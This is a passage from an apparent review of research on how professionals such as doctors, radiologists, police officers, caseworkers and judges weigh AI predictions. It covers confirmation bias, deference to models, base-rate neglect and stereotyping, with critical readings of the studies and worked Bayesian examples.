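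For half the images in each round, participants had a ten-second countdown. The slope from the first analysis was 0.65 without the timer and 0.56 with it. Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, and suggested that automation bias may have taken its place. But the slope is one minus the weight of advice, so a lower slope only means that participants followed the model more. Their separate measure of reliance also rose, from 0.49 to 0.55, a statistically reliable change. They did not repeat the comparison of close and distant predictions for the timed images, so it remains unknown whether time pressure also made the pathologists care less about whether the model agreed with them.

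### When doctor and model make the same mistake

Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 11 physicians from three Swedish hospitals to judge children's risk of recurrent ear infections. The physicians judged each case alone first, then could revise their answer after seeing a model's output and again after seeing an explanation of it. They made 330 judgements in total, describing their reasoning aloud as they worked. The model was right 60% of the time.

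Rosenbacke classifies the errors by whether the physician, the model or both were wrong at the start. In a "true conflict" error, the physician keeps a wrong answer even though the model's is correct. In a "false conflict" error, the physician gives up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. In false confirmation, which accounted for over two-thirds of all errors, both are wrong and the physician stays wrong. Rosbach and colleagues, who took the concept of false confirmation from Rosenbacke's work, report that almost none of the physicians changed a wrong diagnosis once the model's output matched it.

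The two-thirds figure doesn't measure how much harm the model's agreement did. A physician who was wrong alone and stayed wrong might have made the same error without the model. Measuring the harm would require a second group of physicians who reconsider their answers without seeing any output. The share also depends heavily on how well people handle disagreement with the model. Suppose that a physician is right in 70 of every 100 yes-or-no cases and a model in 60, that their errors are independent, and that the physician never changes an answer the model agrees with. Both are then wrong in 12 cases, and those errors remain however the physician handles disagreements.

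| What the physician does when the model disagrees | Final errors | False confirmations as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always keeps own answer | 30 | 40% |
| Always adopts the model's answer | 40 | 30% |
| Always picks whichever answer is right | 12 | 100% |

The physician who makes the fewest errors has the highest share of false confirmations. A share above two-thirds could mean that Rosenbacke's physicians handled disagreement well, or that they and the model tended to be wrong about the same children.

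The physicians' spoken comments are better evidence of bias. Rosenbacke reports that they appeared to trust the model blindly when it confirmed a wrong diagnosis, and did not look for more information. This is one-sided search, the first of the three forms of confirmation bias. However, the study had only 11 physicians, and Rosenbacke notes that the presence of a researcher asking questions may have changed how they behaved.

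The question matters for hospitals that want to use a model as a second opinion. The ethicists Kempt and Nagel have proposed accepting the model's opinion unless it differs significantly from the first doctor's, while Jongsma and Sand want a second human opinion whether or not the model agrees. In *AI and XAI second opinion*, Rosenbacke and three colleagues warn that agreement can hide errors that are extremely hard to detect. The seriousness of this problem depends on how often the doctor and the model are wrong about the same patients, which a hospital following Kempt and Nagel's rule would need to know.

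### Psychologists, police officers and child-welfare teams

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental-health professionals and psychology students written patient cases, with assessments and triage recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the recommendations more, and rated themselves more likely to accept them, when the recommendations matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that departed from their judgement. The acceptance ratings may differ from how far participants would actually have moved towards the advice.

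*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) describes an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers. The officers were presented with a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and in each case had to help fence off the area by choosing between two locations. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of the locations. The recommendation either fitted or contradicted the officers' professional intuition, and came with or without an explanation.

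Across 294 observations, police officers trusted and followed recommendations more when these matched their intuition than when they contradicted it. Explanations did not affect the officers' trust, which is surprising if people treat explanations as support for an output. Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers are prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias.

The evidence against automation bias is the stronger half of that conclusion. People can "follow" a recommendation they already agree with without being influenced by the model. Officers who ignored the system entirely and chose the intuitive location 80% of the time would appear to follow 80% of the recommendations that fit their intuition and only 20% of those that contradicted it. A group that saw no recommendation would have shown how much of the difference came from the system. The trust ratings do not have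 this problem, but officers who were unsure how good the system was had some reason to rate it higher when it agreed with them.

Experiments like these use invented cases. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of real meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. For a randomly assigned subset of the reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The county told teams to discuss the case and reach an initial view before looking at the score.

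Eiermann and colleagues found that when a score matched the teams' own view, the teams acknowledged it and moved on. The researchers found no case in which anyone questioned such a score. Teams mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, teams looked for reasons why it might be wrong. Some said it gave too much weight to a family's history. Others attributed the score to particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking, or said the model lacked context. One team decided against investigating a family with a score of 19 because the concerns behind it were old and the agency had already looked into them.

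Many of these objections were reasonable. The score used only historical records and did not reflect the new report, as caseworkers had learned in training. A team that has just read about a child's injury has important evidence that the model lacks. But the score lacked the same evidence when it agreed with the team, and nobody objected then. Lord, Ross and Lepper's participants were similarly one-sided about the death-penalty studies. In any single meeting, a busy team can reasonably skip examining a score that will not change its decision. But if every team does this, errors that the team and the model share will go unnoticed.

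Eiermann and colleagues identified only two cases in which a score changed the decision. Both scores were high (16 and 20), and both made the team more willing to act. The researchers also found no significant relationship between the scores and the decisions to investigate, and took this as confirmation that the scores had rarely changed anyone's mind. The estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence of this. Given its margin of error, the odds of an investigation could have been about three times as high for a family with a score of 20 as for a family with a score of 1.

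Results from one county do not show that such tools have no effect. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment, with a sample of 4,681, in which child-welfare teams could choose whether to consult a similar score. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions, and the experimenters found that access to the tool benefited children.

### How far radiologists depart from Bayes' rule

None of these studies establishes how much weight the professionals should have given the model. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, addressed that question with radiologists reading chest X-rays. They varied whether the radiologists saw a model's predictions and the patient's clinical history, each independently of the other, and asked them to estimate the probability that the patient had various conditions. They could then compare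 how each radiologist's estimates changed with the change Bayes' rule would recommend given the same information.

The radiologists gave the model's prediction too little weight relative to their own information, and they treated the two as independent even though both came largely from the same image. As a result, the predictions did not consistently improve their accuracy. The economists calculated that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case to either the radiologist or the model than to have the radiologist decide with the model's help.

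Together, these two mistakes can look very much like confirmation bias, but neither is, because neither depends on whether the radiologist likes the prediction. In the earlier loan example, the officer estimates a 26% risk of default after noticing an applicant's irregular income, and the model also relies on income. An officer who allowed for this overlap would raise the estimate to 41% if the model flags the applicant and lower it to 6% if it doesn't. An officer who treats the model as independent and gives it only half its proper weight (an exponent of 0.5 on the likelihood ratio) would instead estimate 50% after a flag and 14% after no flag. This second officer reacts too strongly when the prediction agrees with the evidence from the irregular income and too weakly when it disagrees, without favouring either conclusion.

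This matters for the pathology study, in which the pathologists and the model were also given the same images. Even solid evidence that the pathologists gave more weight to predictions close to their own judgements would not show that they wanted to be right or looked for support. They might not have noticed that the model's predictions drew on evidence they had already used. The remedy would then be to tell people what the model's output is based on, rather than to warn them about their own stubbornness.

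### When professionals defer to the model

Other experiments found that professionals deferred to the model too easily. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes the best-known example, by Dratsch and colleagues. They had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

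| Radiologists' experience | Correct answers with a right suggestion | Correct answers with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these radiologists had accepted only suggestions that agreed with their own reading, wrong suggestions would have done much less damage. Even the very experienced radiologists chose the correct category less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Because the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, help from the right ones may account for part of the gap, but this seems unlikely to explain a fall of 60 percentage points among the least experienced readers.

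A missing warning can also mislead people. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten readers from the British breast-screening service. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same examinations without the AI. The effect may not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the experimenters attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

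People also defer to AI advice after they have given their own answer. Dratsch's radiologists saw the suggestion as they read each image, so they might have deferred only because they had not yet formed a view. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, had 50 general practitioners diagnose skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. On ordinary cases with correct advice, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct treatment plans by 29, while the doctors' average confidence rose by 5.7 points.

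Rosenbacke and colleagues found something similar in a larger German dataset, in which 109 clinicians diagnosed melanoma with a model that was right 80% of the time. The clinicians corrected some of their errors when the model disagreed with them, but they also abandoned correct diagnoses when the model was wrong, which cancelled most of the gain. In a reply, the researchers who had collected the data added that in 3.9% of cases a clinician dropped a correct diagnosis even though the model agreed with it. Clinicians evidently sometimes change their minds for reasons other than being contradicted, so a study that attributes every switch to the model will slightly overstate its influence.

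In the bachelor's thesis *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions*, Victor Rosenbacke (2026) analysed 4,905 decisions that dermatologists made alone, with a model, and with a model that explained its output. The dermatologists rarely revised a diagnosis when the model agreed with it, but often did when the model disagreed. These revisions greatly improved accuracy when the model was right and greatly reduced it when the model was wrong. Even the best-performing quarter of dermatologists did not reliably detect the errors they shared with the model.

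The thesis calls the first of these patterns, keeping a diagnosis after a model has agreed with it, "confirmation inertia". Under Bayes' rule, however, this is the correct response if the model is better than chance. The dermatologists readily changed their minds when the model contradicted them, which is evidence against strong confirmation bias. Their main problem was that they could not tell when the model was right to contradict them.

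The harm in these experiments also depends on how often the experimenters made the model wrong. In Dratsch's test set, 30% of the suggestions were incorrect, and Sánchez points out that this is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Following a more accurate system can help patients. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard reading.

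### What makes people hold firm or give way

The child-welfare caseworkers had a fresh report, knowledge of local services and a sense of which informants to trust, all of which the model lacked, whereas the radiologists reading mammograms had the same image as the supposed AI. Private information gives people better grounds for resisting a model, but also makes excuses easier to find. A contradicting output is harder to explain away when the only evidence is an ambiguous image.

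How much to trust a model also depends on its apparent record. After seeing ten correct suggestions out of ten, someone who started with no idea of the system's accuracy should expect it to be right about 92% of the time. On that basis, it was sensible for Dratsch's radiologists to give its suggestions a lot of weight, and Collins's objection to calling such behaviour a bias also applies here. The Colorado caseworkers had much less reason to trust their tool. They had three hours of training on it, and some admitted that they did not know what went into the score or what it meant.

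The consequences of each kind of mistake may determine which contradictory predictions people accept. In Colorado, both changed decisions moved toward protecting a child. Eiermann and colleagues link this to the larger trial in the same county, in which access to the score made caseworkers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but no more likely to dismiss low-risk ones. A caseworker who dismisses a report despite a score of 20 will find that decision hard to defend if the child is later harmed. Confirmation bias alone would not predict this pattern, because it should make teams equally reluctant to reverse decisions to dismiss and decisions to investigate.

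Sánchez suggests that people tend to follow wrong advice when they cannot easily check it. That fits the mammogram results, but not a trial by Goh and colleagues in the same review. They gave 50 physicians difficult written cases, and half of the physicians could also use GPT-4, a language model now well out of date. The median score was 92% for GPT-4 alone, 76% for physicians with access to it and 74% for those without. GPT-4's advice was hard to check, yet the physicians would have done much better if they had deferred to it. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression, though the trial did not test this. The physicians also chose what to ask the model, so some may never have received the answer it gave when working alone.

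The evidence on whether experience helps people resist wrong suggestions is mixed. In Dratsch's experiment, the most experienced radiologists were the least swayed by them. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that newer workers' decisions were closer to the model's scores than those of senior colleagues who had worked there before the tool arrived. In the melanoma data, however, the most experienced clinicians were especially likely to give up a correct diagnosis. Resistance is also easy to mistake for good judgement, since a senior worker who ignores every score will reject the correct ones too.

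In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026) had six dental students, six general dentists and six dental radiologists each check 369 tooth surfaces for early decay, first alone and then, at least four weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. With the tool, all three groups' answers moved towards its pattern of detections. That helped the students, whose odds of a more accurate rating rose by 21%. The radiologists had been more accurate than the tool when working alone, and their odds fell by 13%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

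The study reports that the dentists' confidence generally rose in all three groups when they used the tool, including among the radiologists, who became no more accurate. It does not report whether the dentists gave more weight to the tool when it agreed with their first answer, though their two sets of ratings could help to show this.

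## Judging a case by how typical it looks

Chest pain is the textbook sign of a heart attack, but a heart attack can also cause little more than nausea, weakness or a mild squeezing in the chest. A doctor who judges patients by their resemblance to the typical case may reject a model's sound prediction that a patient with these milder symptoms is at high risk. The doctor may also believe a model's alarm for a rare disease because the flagged patient seems to resemble people who have it, without considering how uncommon it is.

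### Heart attacks that do not look like heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) compared doctors' decisions to test for a heart attack with a model's estimates of the risk, using data from 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. The doctors never saw the estimates, so the study can show where their judgement differed from a sound prediction, but not how they would have responded to one.

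Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model on patients whom doctors had tested, to predict whether a test would lead to treatment for a blocked artery, and then applied it to other patients. The model used 16,405 facts on record at the start of a visit, including age, past diagnoses, laboratory results and the patient's main symptom. Doctors ordered tests in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients were then treated. Testing cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved in the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, and about $46,000 in the fifth with the highest. Yet doctors tested only 38% of all patients whose predicted risk was that high.

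A disagreement between doctors and a model doesn't show who is right, because doctors see things the model does not, such as how the patient looks and the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The model's estimates implied that testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had passed over would give 2,738 positive results, an implausible figure about ten times as high as the number the doctors' own tests had found. When the researchers added ECG data for patients who had it, the estimated risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients, so the doctors evidently had good reasons for some of their decisions.

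Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked at what happened to the untested patients. In the top two of ten risk bands, 8.3% died or had a serious heart problem within 30 days, while common clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk reaches 2%. Among high-risk patients who had neither a heart-attack test nor an ECG, 4.3% had one of these events, and the doctors seem not to have suspected a heart problem at all. If they had recognised the danger but thought these patients too frail for treatment, they would still have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

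The researchers also compared hospital shifts that tested more patients with shifts that tested fewer. For the average patient, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. For patients in the highest-risk fifth, deaths over the following year were about a third lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest. This comparison assumes that the shifts differed only in testing. That assumption is reasonable, because patients' age, sex and income were similar across shifts and their predicted risk differed only slightly. The comparison is therefore strong evidence that doctors were wrong not to test some patients.

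### The part played by typical symptoms

To explain the mistakes, Mullainathan and Obermeyer turned to an economic model of stereotyping. In this model, a doctor who sees a symptom judges the risk of a blockage as

$$P(\text{blockage} \mid \text{symptom}) \times g\!\left(\frac{P(\text{symptom} \mid \text{blockage})}{P(\text{symptom} \mid \text{no blockage})}\right)$$

The first term is the correct probability. The fraction is the symptom's likelihood ratio, which measures how typical the symptom is of a blockage compared with other conditions. The function *g* can be any function that rises with this ratio. The correct probability already reflects the likelihood ratio, so the doctor in effect counts the symptom twice.

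Suppose that 2% of patients have a blockage, and that 50% of them and 10% of other patients come in with chest pain. The likelihood ratio is 5, and the correct risk for a patient with chest pain is about 9%. If *g* doubles the estimate at a ratio of 5, the doctor puts the risk at about 19%. When a symptom such as dizziness is less common in blockage patients than in others, *g* can shrink the estimate instead, and the doctor may send home a patient whose other characteristics point to danger.

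The researchers identified nine symptoms that were more common among patients with a blockage than among others, then estimated each patient's risk again from those symptoms alone. This second estimate strongly predicted who got a test even after accounting for the full risk estimate, which it should not have done if doctors gave the symptoms their proper weight. The 7% of patients with the most typical symptoms were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test than expected from their full risk, the same increase as moving from the middle of the risk range to the 98th percentile. Their tests were no more likely to be positive than the full estimate had indicated.

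This is good evidence that doctors over-test patients who look typical, but the evidence that they miss patients who look atypical is weaker. In the study, 99.4% of the high-risk untested patients were in the fifth of patients whose risk from typical symptoms was lowest relative to their full risk. But the measure subtracts the full risk, so nearly any high-risk patient would be in that fifth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also call these results limited, because nine yes-or-no symptoms allow only a narrow range of estimates.

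Other explanations probably account for some of the errors. The model that best predicted the doctors' decisions used 49 variables, whereas the one that best predicted actual risk used 224. Doctors may therefore miss patients whose risk comes from many small facts. Chest pain is vivid as well as typical, and a doctor who sends home a patient with chest pain would find a missed heart attack hard to defend. The data cannot fully separate the effect of resemblance from the effects of vividness and caution.

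### When a person should overrule the model

In a 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction, the American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known argument for overruling a formula. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Psychologists still call this the "broken leg" argument.

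Meehl meant the broken-leg case as a narrow exception. His book quotes another psychologist, Gordon Allport, who rejected applying group frequencies to individuals at all. Allport thought it a fatal error to reason that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. On his view, every case would be an exception, and no formula would ever be much use.

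Under Bayes' rule, this exception is narrow. A 90% chance that someone will go out is odds of 9 to 1, so a new fact should lower the estimate below 50% only if it is more than nine times as common among people who stay at home as among people who go out. A broken leg easily meets this condition. The fact must also be one the formula has not already used, for the same reason that the loan officer should not count an irregular income twice. Chest pain would not qualify, because the heart-attack model's input included the patient's main symptom. An abnormal ECG would be a much better reason to depart from the model's estimate, since the model had no ECG data.

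People who overrule algorithms often lack such a reason. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who decided whether to release defendants before trial. The judges worked in one American city between 2016 and 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. They could see an algorithm's risk score, its recommendation and reports on the information it had used, such as prior arrests.

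When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and most of them did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and overreacted less to highly salient events. The first difference is what we would expect from Meehl's argument. The second is only indirect evidence about the representativeness heuristic, because an event can be salient without making a defendant resemble a typical offender.

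### Alarms for rare diseases

In the second kind of error, the person believes the model too readily. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease. A model flags 90% of those who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and the model flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 people flagged have the disease, so a flagged person has about an 8% chance of having it.

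As in the loan example, 90% is the share of sick people whom the model flags, not the share of flagged people who are sick, though many people would give it as the answer. Mikhaylova and colleagues describe a substitution that psychologists have found behind this sort of error, in which people judge how good the evidence for an outcome is instead of how likely the outcome is. An alarm from a 90% accurate model is good evidence, and it makes the flagged person look like a typical patient. Both would be true whether the disease was common or rare, but the chance that the flagged person is sick depends on how common it is.

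| People with the disease, per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |

The intuitive answer is correct only when half of the people have the disease. When 1% have it, an alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated risk eightfold, which may justify a second test but would rarely justify treatment. Without an alarm, the estimated risk falls to about 1 in 900.

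### Learning the base rate from the cases

In problems like this one, people read the base rate as a number. Experiments suggest that people also learn it from experience when they work through hundreds of cases.

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) assembled mammograms from 758 women screened in Stockholm, half of whom were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Three radiologists assessed the mammograms without knowing this proportion. They recalled 81% of the women with cancer for further checks, but also 33% of the healthy women. Other radiologists had originally assessed the same women in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and had recalled 61% of those with cancer and 2% of the healthy women.

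Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study radiologists gradually realised how many of the women had cancer and unconsciously became more willing to recall them. This would be the opposite of base-rate neglect, and a sensible response when half the cases are cancers. But unlike the study radiologists, the original radiologists knew about the women's symptoms and past biopsies, and their decisions affected real patients. The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from prevalence.

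A shift this large would greatly increase false recalls in ordinary screening. If 1% of women had cancer, the original recall rates would produce about 6 true and 16 false recalls per 1,000 women, while the study radiologists' rates would produce about 8 true and 324 false recalls.

Six weeks later, the radiologists assessed the mammograms again with a commercial AI system, whose threshold for raising an alarm suited ordinary screening. They now recalled 75% of the women with cancer and 14% of the healthy women. They changed 168 individual readings from suspicious to clear and six from clear to suspicious. Of those 168 readings, 57 were of women who had cancer. The AI moved the radiologists back towards the standards of ordinary screening, so they made far fewer false recalls but also found 23 fewer cancers. The session with AI always came second, so familiarity with the task may explain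 some of the change.

Checking identity documents poses a similar problem, because impostors are rare. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 78 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man, with a prediction from a real face-recognition model beside each pair. Participants judged three blocks of 40 pairs, in which 50%, 10% or 5% were mismatches, and were not told these proportions. They were about equally accurate in all three blocks, but leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare.

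Again, people seem to have picked up the base rate and used it. This helps them judge the many genuine travellers correctly but makes them more likely to miss an impostor. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier experiment without AI in which people missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, and two others that found no reliable difference in accuracy.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether people discount alarms for rare events. The model was wrong about three pairs in every block, so its overall accuracy stayed the same, but its "mismatch" predictions were less reliable when mismatches were rarer. In the balanced block, 18 of its 19 mismatch predictions were right, compared with 3 of 5 when 10% of pairs were mismatches and 1 of 3 when 5% were. Ideally, participants would have trusted a mismatch prediction much less in the 5% block than in the balanced one. The main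 analyses do not separate false alarms from missed mismatches, and there were so few of either that chance or one unusually difficult pair could have determined the result.

### When the model distorts the base rate

People can also pick up a false base rate from the model itself if its training data contained far more cases of one outcome than of others, which engineers call class imbalance. In an experiment reported in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people in Britain, most with little medical knowledge, diagnosed imaginary patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The participants had read that colds are the most common human disease and that dengue is very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases.

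Participants used two models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue. For each model, participants judged 60 patients, first on their own and then with the model's diagnosis. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time.

Advice from the balanced model reduced the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by 21%, while advice from the skewed model raised them by about 58%. As the trials went on, participants using the skewed model also chose dengue more often before they saw its advice. The skewed model influenced them even though they seem to have distrusted it. By the study's measure, they switched from a wrong answer to the model's correct one only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced model.

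Von Felten and colleagues conclude that the skewed model amplified base-rate neglect, but their own results make this hard to accept as stated. Before any advice, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. The researchers interpret this as no neglect of dengue's rarity, in which case the model had no neglect to amplify. But judged by the description participants had read, they chose dengue far too often. The imaginary patients also came from artificial data with equal numbers of the three diseases, so a participant who ignored the description might have got more answers right than one who used it.

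A simpler reading is that participants inferred from the model's outputs how common dengue was. Nobody told them which diagnoses were correct, and someone who sees a diagnostic tool report dengue again and again might reasonably suspect an outbreak. Neglect and inference need different remedies. A reminder that dengue is rare might help someone who has forgotten this, but someone who has inferred an outbreak needs to know that the training data were skewed.

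### Counts instead of percentages

The calculation of 9 true alarms among 108 used natural frequencies, which are probabilities stated as counts of cases. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that this format helps people reason with base rates. They gave problems, many of them medical, to students with no training in Bayes' rule. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of the problems that used the standard percentages and in 46% of those that used counts.

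The format helps because the counts already contain the base rate. With percentages, a person has to multiply 1% by 90% and 99% by 10%, then divide the first result by the sum of both. With counts, the person only has to see that there are 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. Some counts leave out the base rate, however. "90 of every 100 sick people and 10 of every 100 healthy people" doesn't show how many people are sick, so it can lead to the same mistake as percentages.

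Later research confirmed that counts, or natural frequencies, help, though less than the first results suggested. McDowell and Jacobs pooled the research in 2017 and found that about 4% of answers were correct when problems used percentages, compared with 24% when they used natural frequencies. Von Felten and colleagues note that people still have to do some mental arithmetic with counts. They suggest icon arrays, which show each person in a population as a small symbol, because earlier studies found that these reduce base-rate neglect in medical decisions.

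A model's display could remove the arithmetic by stating that 9 of every 108 patients the model flags have the disease. The hospital would need to use its own base rate, because in a specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, the correct figure for the same model would be 90 out of 180. Counts would be little help to a doctor who rejects a high risk estimate because the patient doesn't look like a heart-attack patient. That doctor may accept the figures and still think, as Allport might have, that they do not apply to this patient.

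Researchers have studied the use of counts less with model outputs than with textbook problems. Mikhaylova and colleagues mention one attempt, by Cao and colleagues, to communicate a model's confidence with frequency trees, diagrams that divide a population into counts. Confidence in one prediction differs from the share of all alarms that are true, so a test of the format for rare diseases would have to vary the base rate while keeping the model's sensitivity and specificity fixed.

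Mikhaylova and colleagues propose a different solution, a screen that does the calculation. Users would enter their own estimate of the probability, see the model's suggestion and its reliability, and then see the two combined. A slider would show how much their starting estimate matters. The researchers have not yet tested the screen with users, and its result would depend on the starting estimate. If a disease affects 1% of people but a doctor enters 50% because the patient looks like a typical case, an alarm from the model in the example would raise the estimate to 90%, the same answer as someone who ignored the base rate would get.

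## Following or overriding predictions according to group stereotypes

Mullainathan and Obermeyer explained doctors' errors with a model that economists first developed for beliefs about social groups. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) defines a trait as representative of a group when it is more common there than in a comparison group. For example, older people are more common in Florida than in the rest of the United States, so they come to mind first when someone thinks of Floridians. People then overestimate how old Floridians are, although only about 17% are elderly and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44.

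The same can happen with borrowers. Suppose that 10% of one group default, compared with 5% of everyone else. Default is 0.10/0.05 = 2 times as common in the group, while repayment is only 0.90/0.95 = 0.95 times as common. Default is therefore what comes to mind, even though 90% of the group repay. In one version of the model, a person judges the probability of an outcome *t* in group *G* in proportion to

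$$P(t \mid G) \times \left(\frac{P(t \mid G)}{P(t \mid \text{comparison group})}\right)^{\theta}$$

where θ is the strength of the stereotype and zero means accurate beliefs. If θ is 1, default gets 0.10 × 2 = 0.20 and repayment gets 0.90 × 0.947 = 0.85. As shares of their total, these come to 19% and 81%, so the person thinks the group's default rate is nearly twice what it is. The same calculation puts everyone else's rate at about 2.4%, and a true gap of 5 points becomes a perceived gap of nearly 17.

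The stereotype has what Bordalo and colleagues call a "kernel of truth", because the group does default more often. It also depends on which group is used for comparison. Compared with a third group in which 20% default, the first group's representative outcome would be repayment, and the person would put its default rate below 5%. Bordalo and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in Americans' beliefs about the views of Democrats and Republicans. Of the studies they review on race and gender, many report roughly accurate beliefs, and others report that people exaggerate or underestimate the differences.

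A distorted belief about a group can change what someone does with a model output. Suppose the bank's model from earlier, whose flag has a likelihood ratio of 8, is equally accurate for both groups. After a flag, the correct risk is 47% for a member of the first group and 30% for anyone else, but an officer with the exaggerated beliefs would estimate 65% and 17%. If the officer refuses loans when the risk is above 50%, they will follow the flag for members of the first group and override it for everyone else. With accurate beliefs, they would override it for both groups.

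This is selective adherence, following advice more often when it matches a stereotype about the person being judged. The officer here gives the flag the same weight in both cases, and only the starting beliefs differ. People may also give some outputs more weight than others. In an earlier version of their work, Bordalo and colleagues derive from the model a form of confirmation bias in which people overreact to information that confirms a stereotype and ignore information that contradicts it.

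Someone with no stereotype can also make unequal decisions by copying a biased model. To distinguish copying from stereotyping, an experimenter can keep the output fixed and change the group of the person it describes. Only someone influenced by a stereotype will then respond differently. The experiment also needs some participants who see no output, which the study of Dutch police officers lacked.

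### Three Dutch experiments

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) asked people in the Netherlands to imagine that they sat on a school board that could keep only two of three teachers after a trial year. For each teacher, participants read a short evaluation by a personnel officer and saw a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers described the scores as 95% accurate. They told about half the participants that the scores came from a machine-learning algorithm, and the rest that they came from consultants. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe.

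In the first study, with 605 participants, 11.5% of those given an algorithm's score followed it and dismissed the teacher who scored 4, compared with 11.9% of those given a score from consultants. Roughly 80% of each group instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected automation bias, which they defined as following an algorithm more than a human expert despite the same contrary evidence, but found none.

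The second study repeated the task with 904 people and found a similarly small difference between algorithm and consultants (10.8% and 9.5%). This time, the researchers also varied the surname of the teacher with the lowest score, using either a typical Dutch name or El Amrani, which is common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background, a group that often faces negative stereotypes. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed this teacher when she had a Dutch name and 12.3% when her surname was El Amrani.

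The third study, in February 2021, involved 1,345 civil servants, of whom 1,203 were of Dutch descent. The result reversed. They dismissed the low-scored teacher 8.3% of the time when she had a Dutch name and 5.0% when her name was El Amrani.

| Study and source of the score | Dismissed, Dutch surname | Dismissed, Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 2, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
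| Study 3, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Study 3, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc predicted that algorithms would make selective adherence worse by giving people an objective-looking reason to act on a prejudice. The results don't support this. In the second study, the surname made a difference of nearly 7 points with consultants and only 1 point with the algorithm, and the gap between those two figures could be due to chance (p = 0.147). The researchers conclude that people treat human and algorithmic advice alike in this respect. The conclusion is reasonable, but it means the evidence for selective adherence comes mostly from people judging human advice. For the algorithm alone, the data are consistent with anything from a 5-point gap in favour of El Amrani to a 7-point gap against her.

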